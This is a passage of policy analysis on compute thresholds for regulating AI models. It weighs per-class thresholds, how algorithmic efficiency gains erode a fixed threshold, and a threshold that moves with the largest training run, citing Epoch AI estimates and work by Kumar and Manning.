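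Separate thresholds would require regulators to assign every model to a class, which would be difficult because most of the largest models now handle several kinds of data. Even Epoch AI's labels for them are inconsistent. A developer could also add enough images or video to a language model's training data to claim a higher threshold. A lower threshold for a narrow, clearly defined group, such as models trained mainly on biological sequences, is easier to defend than a full set of thresholds by class.

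A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Epoch AI cites estimates that these improvements reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At those rates, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP three years later using between 7 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a reason to lower the threshold, although the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it. Algorithms probably also improve at different rates for different kinds of model, so a single adjustment would not suit all of them.

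Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that moves with the largest training run, for instance one that covers every new model within a factor of ten of that run. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, at a median of about 15 models a year. But it would exclude any class of model that stays more than a factor of ten behind. If the largest run always used 31 times as much compute as the largest video model, no video model would ever be covered, even though the largest would reach 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP by 2030, over 200 times the EU's present threshold for systemic risk.
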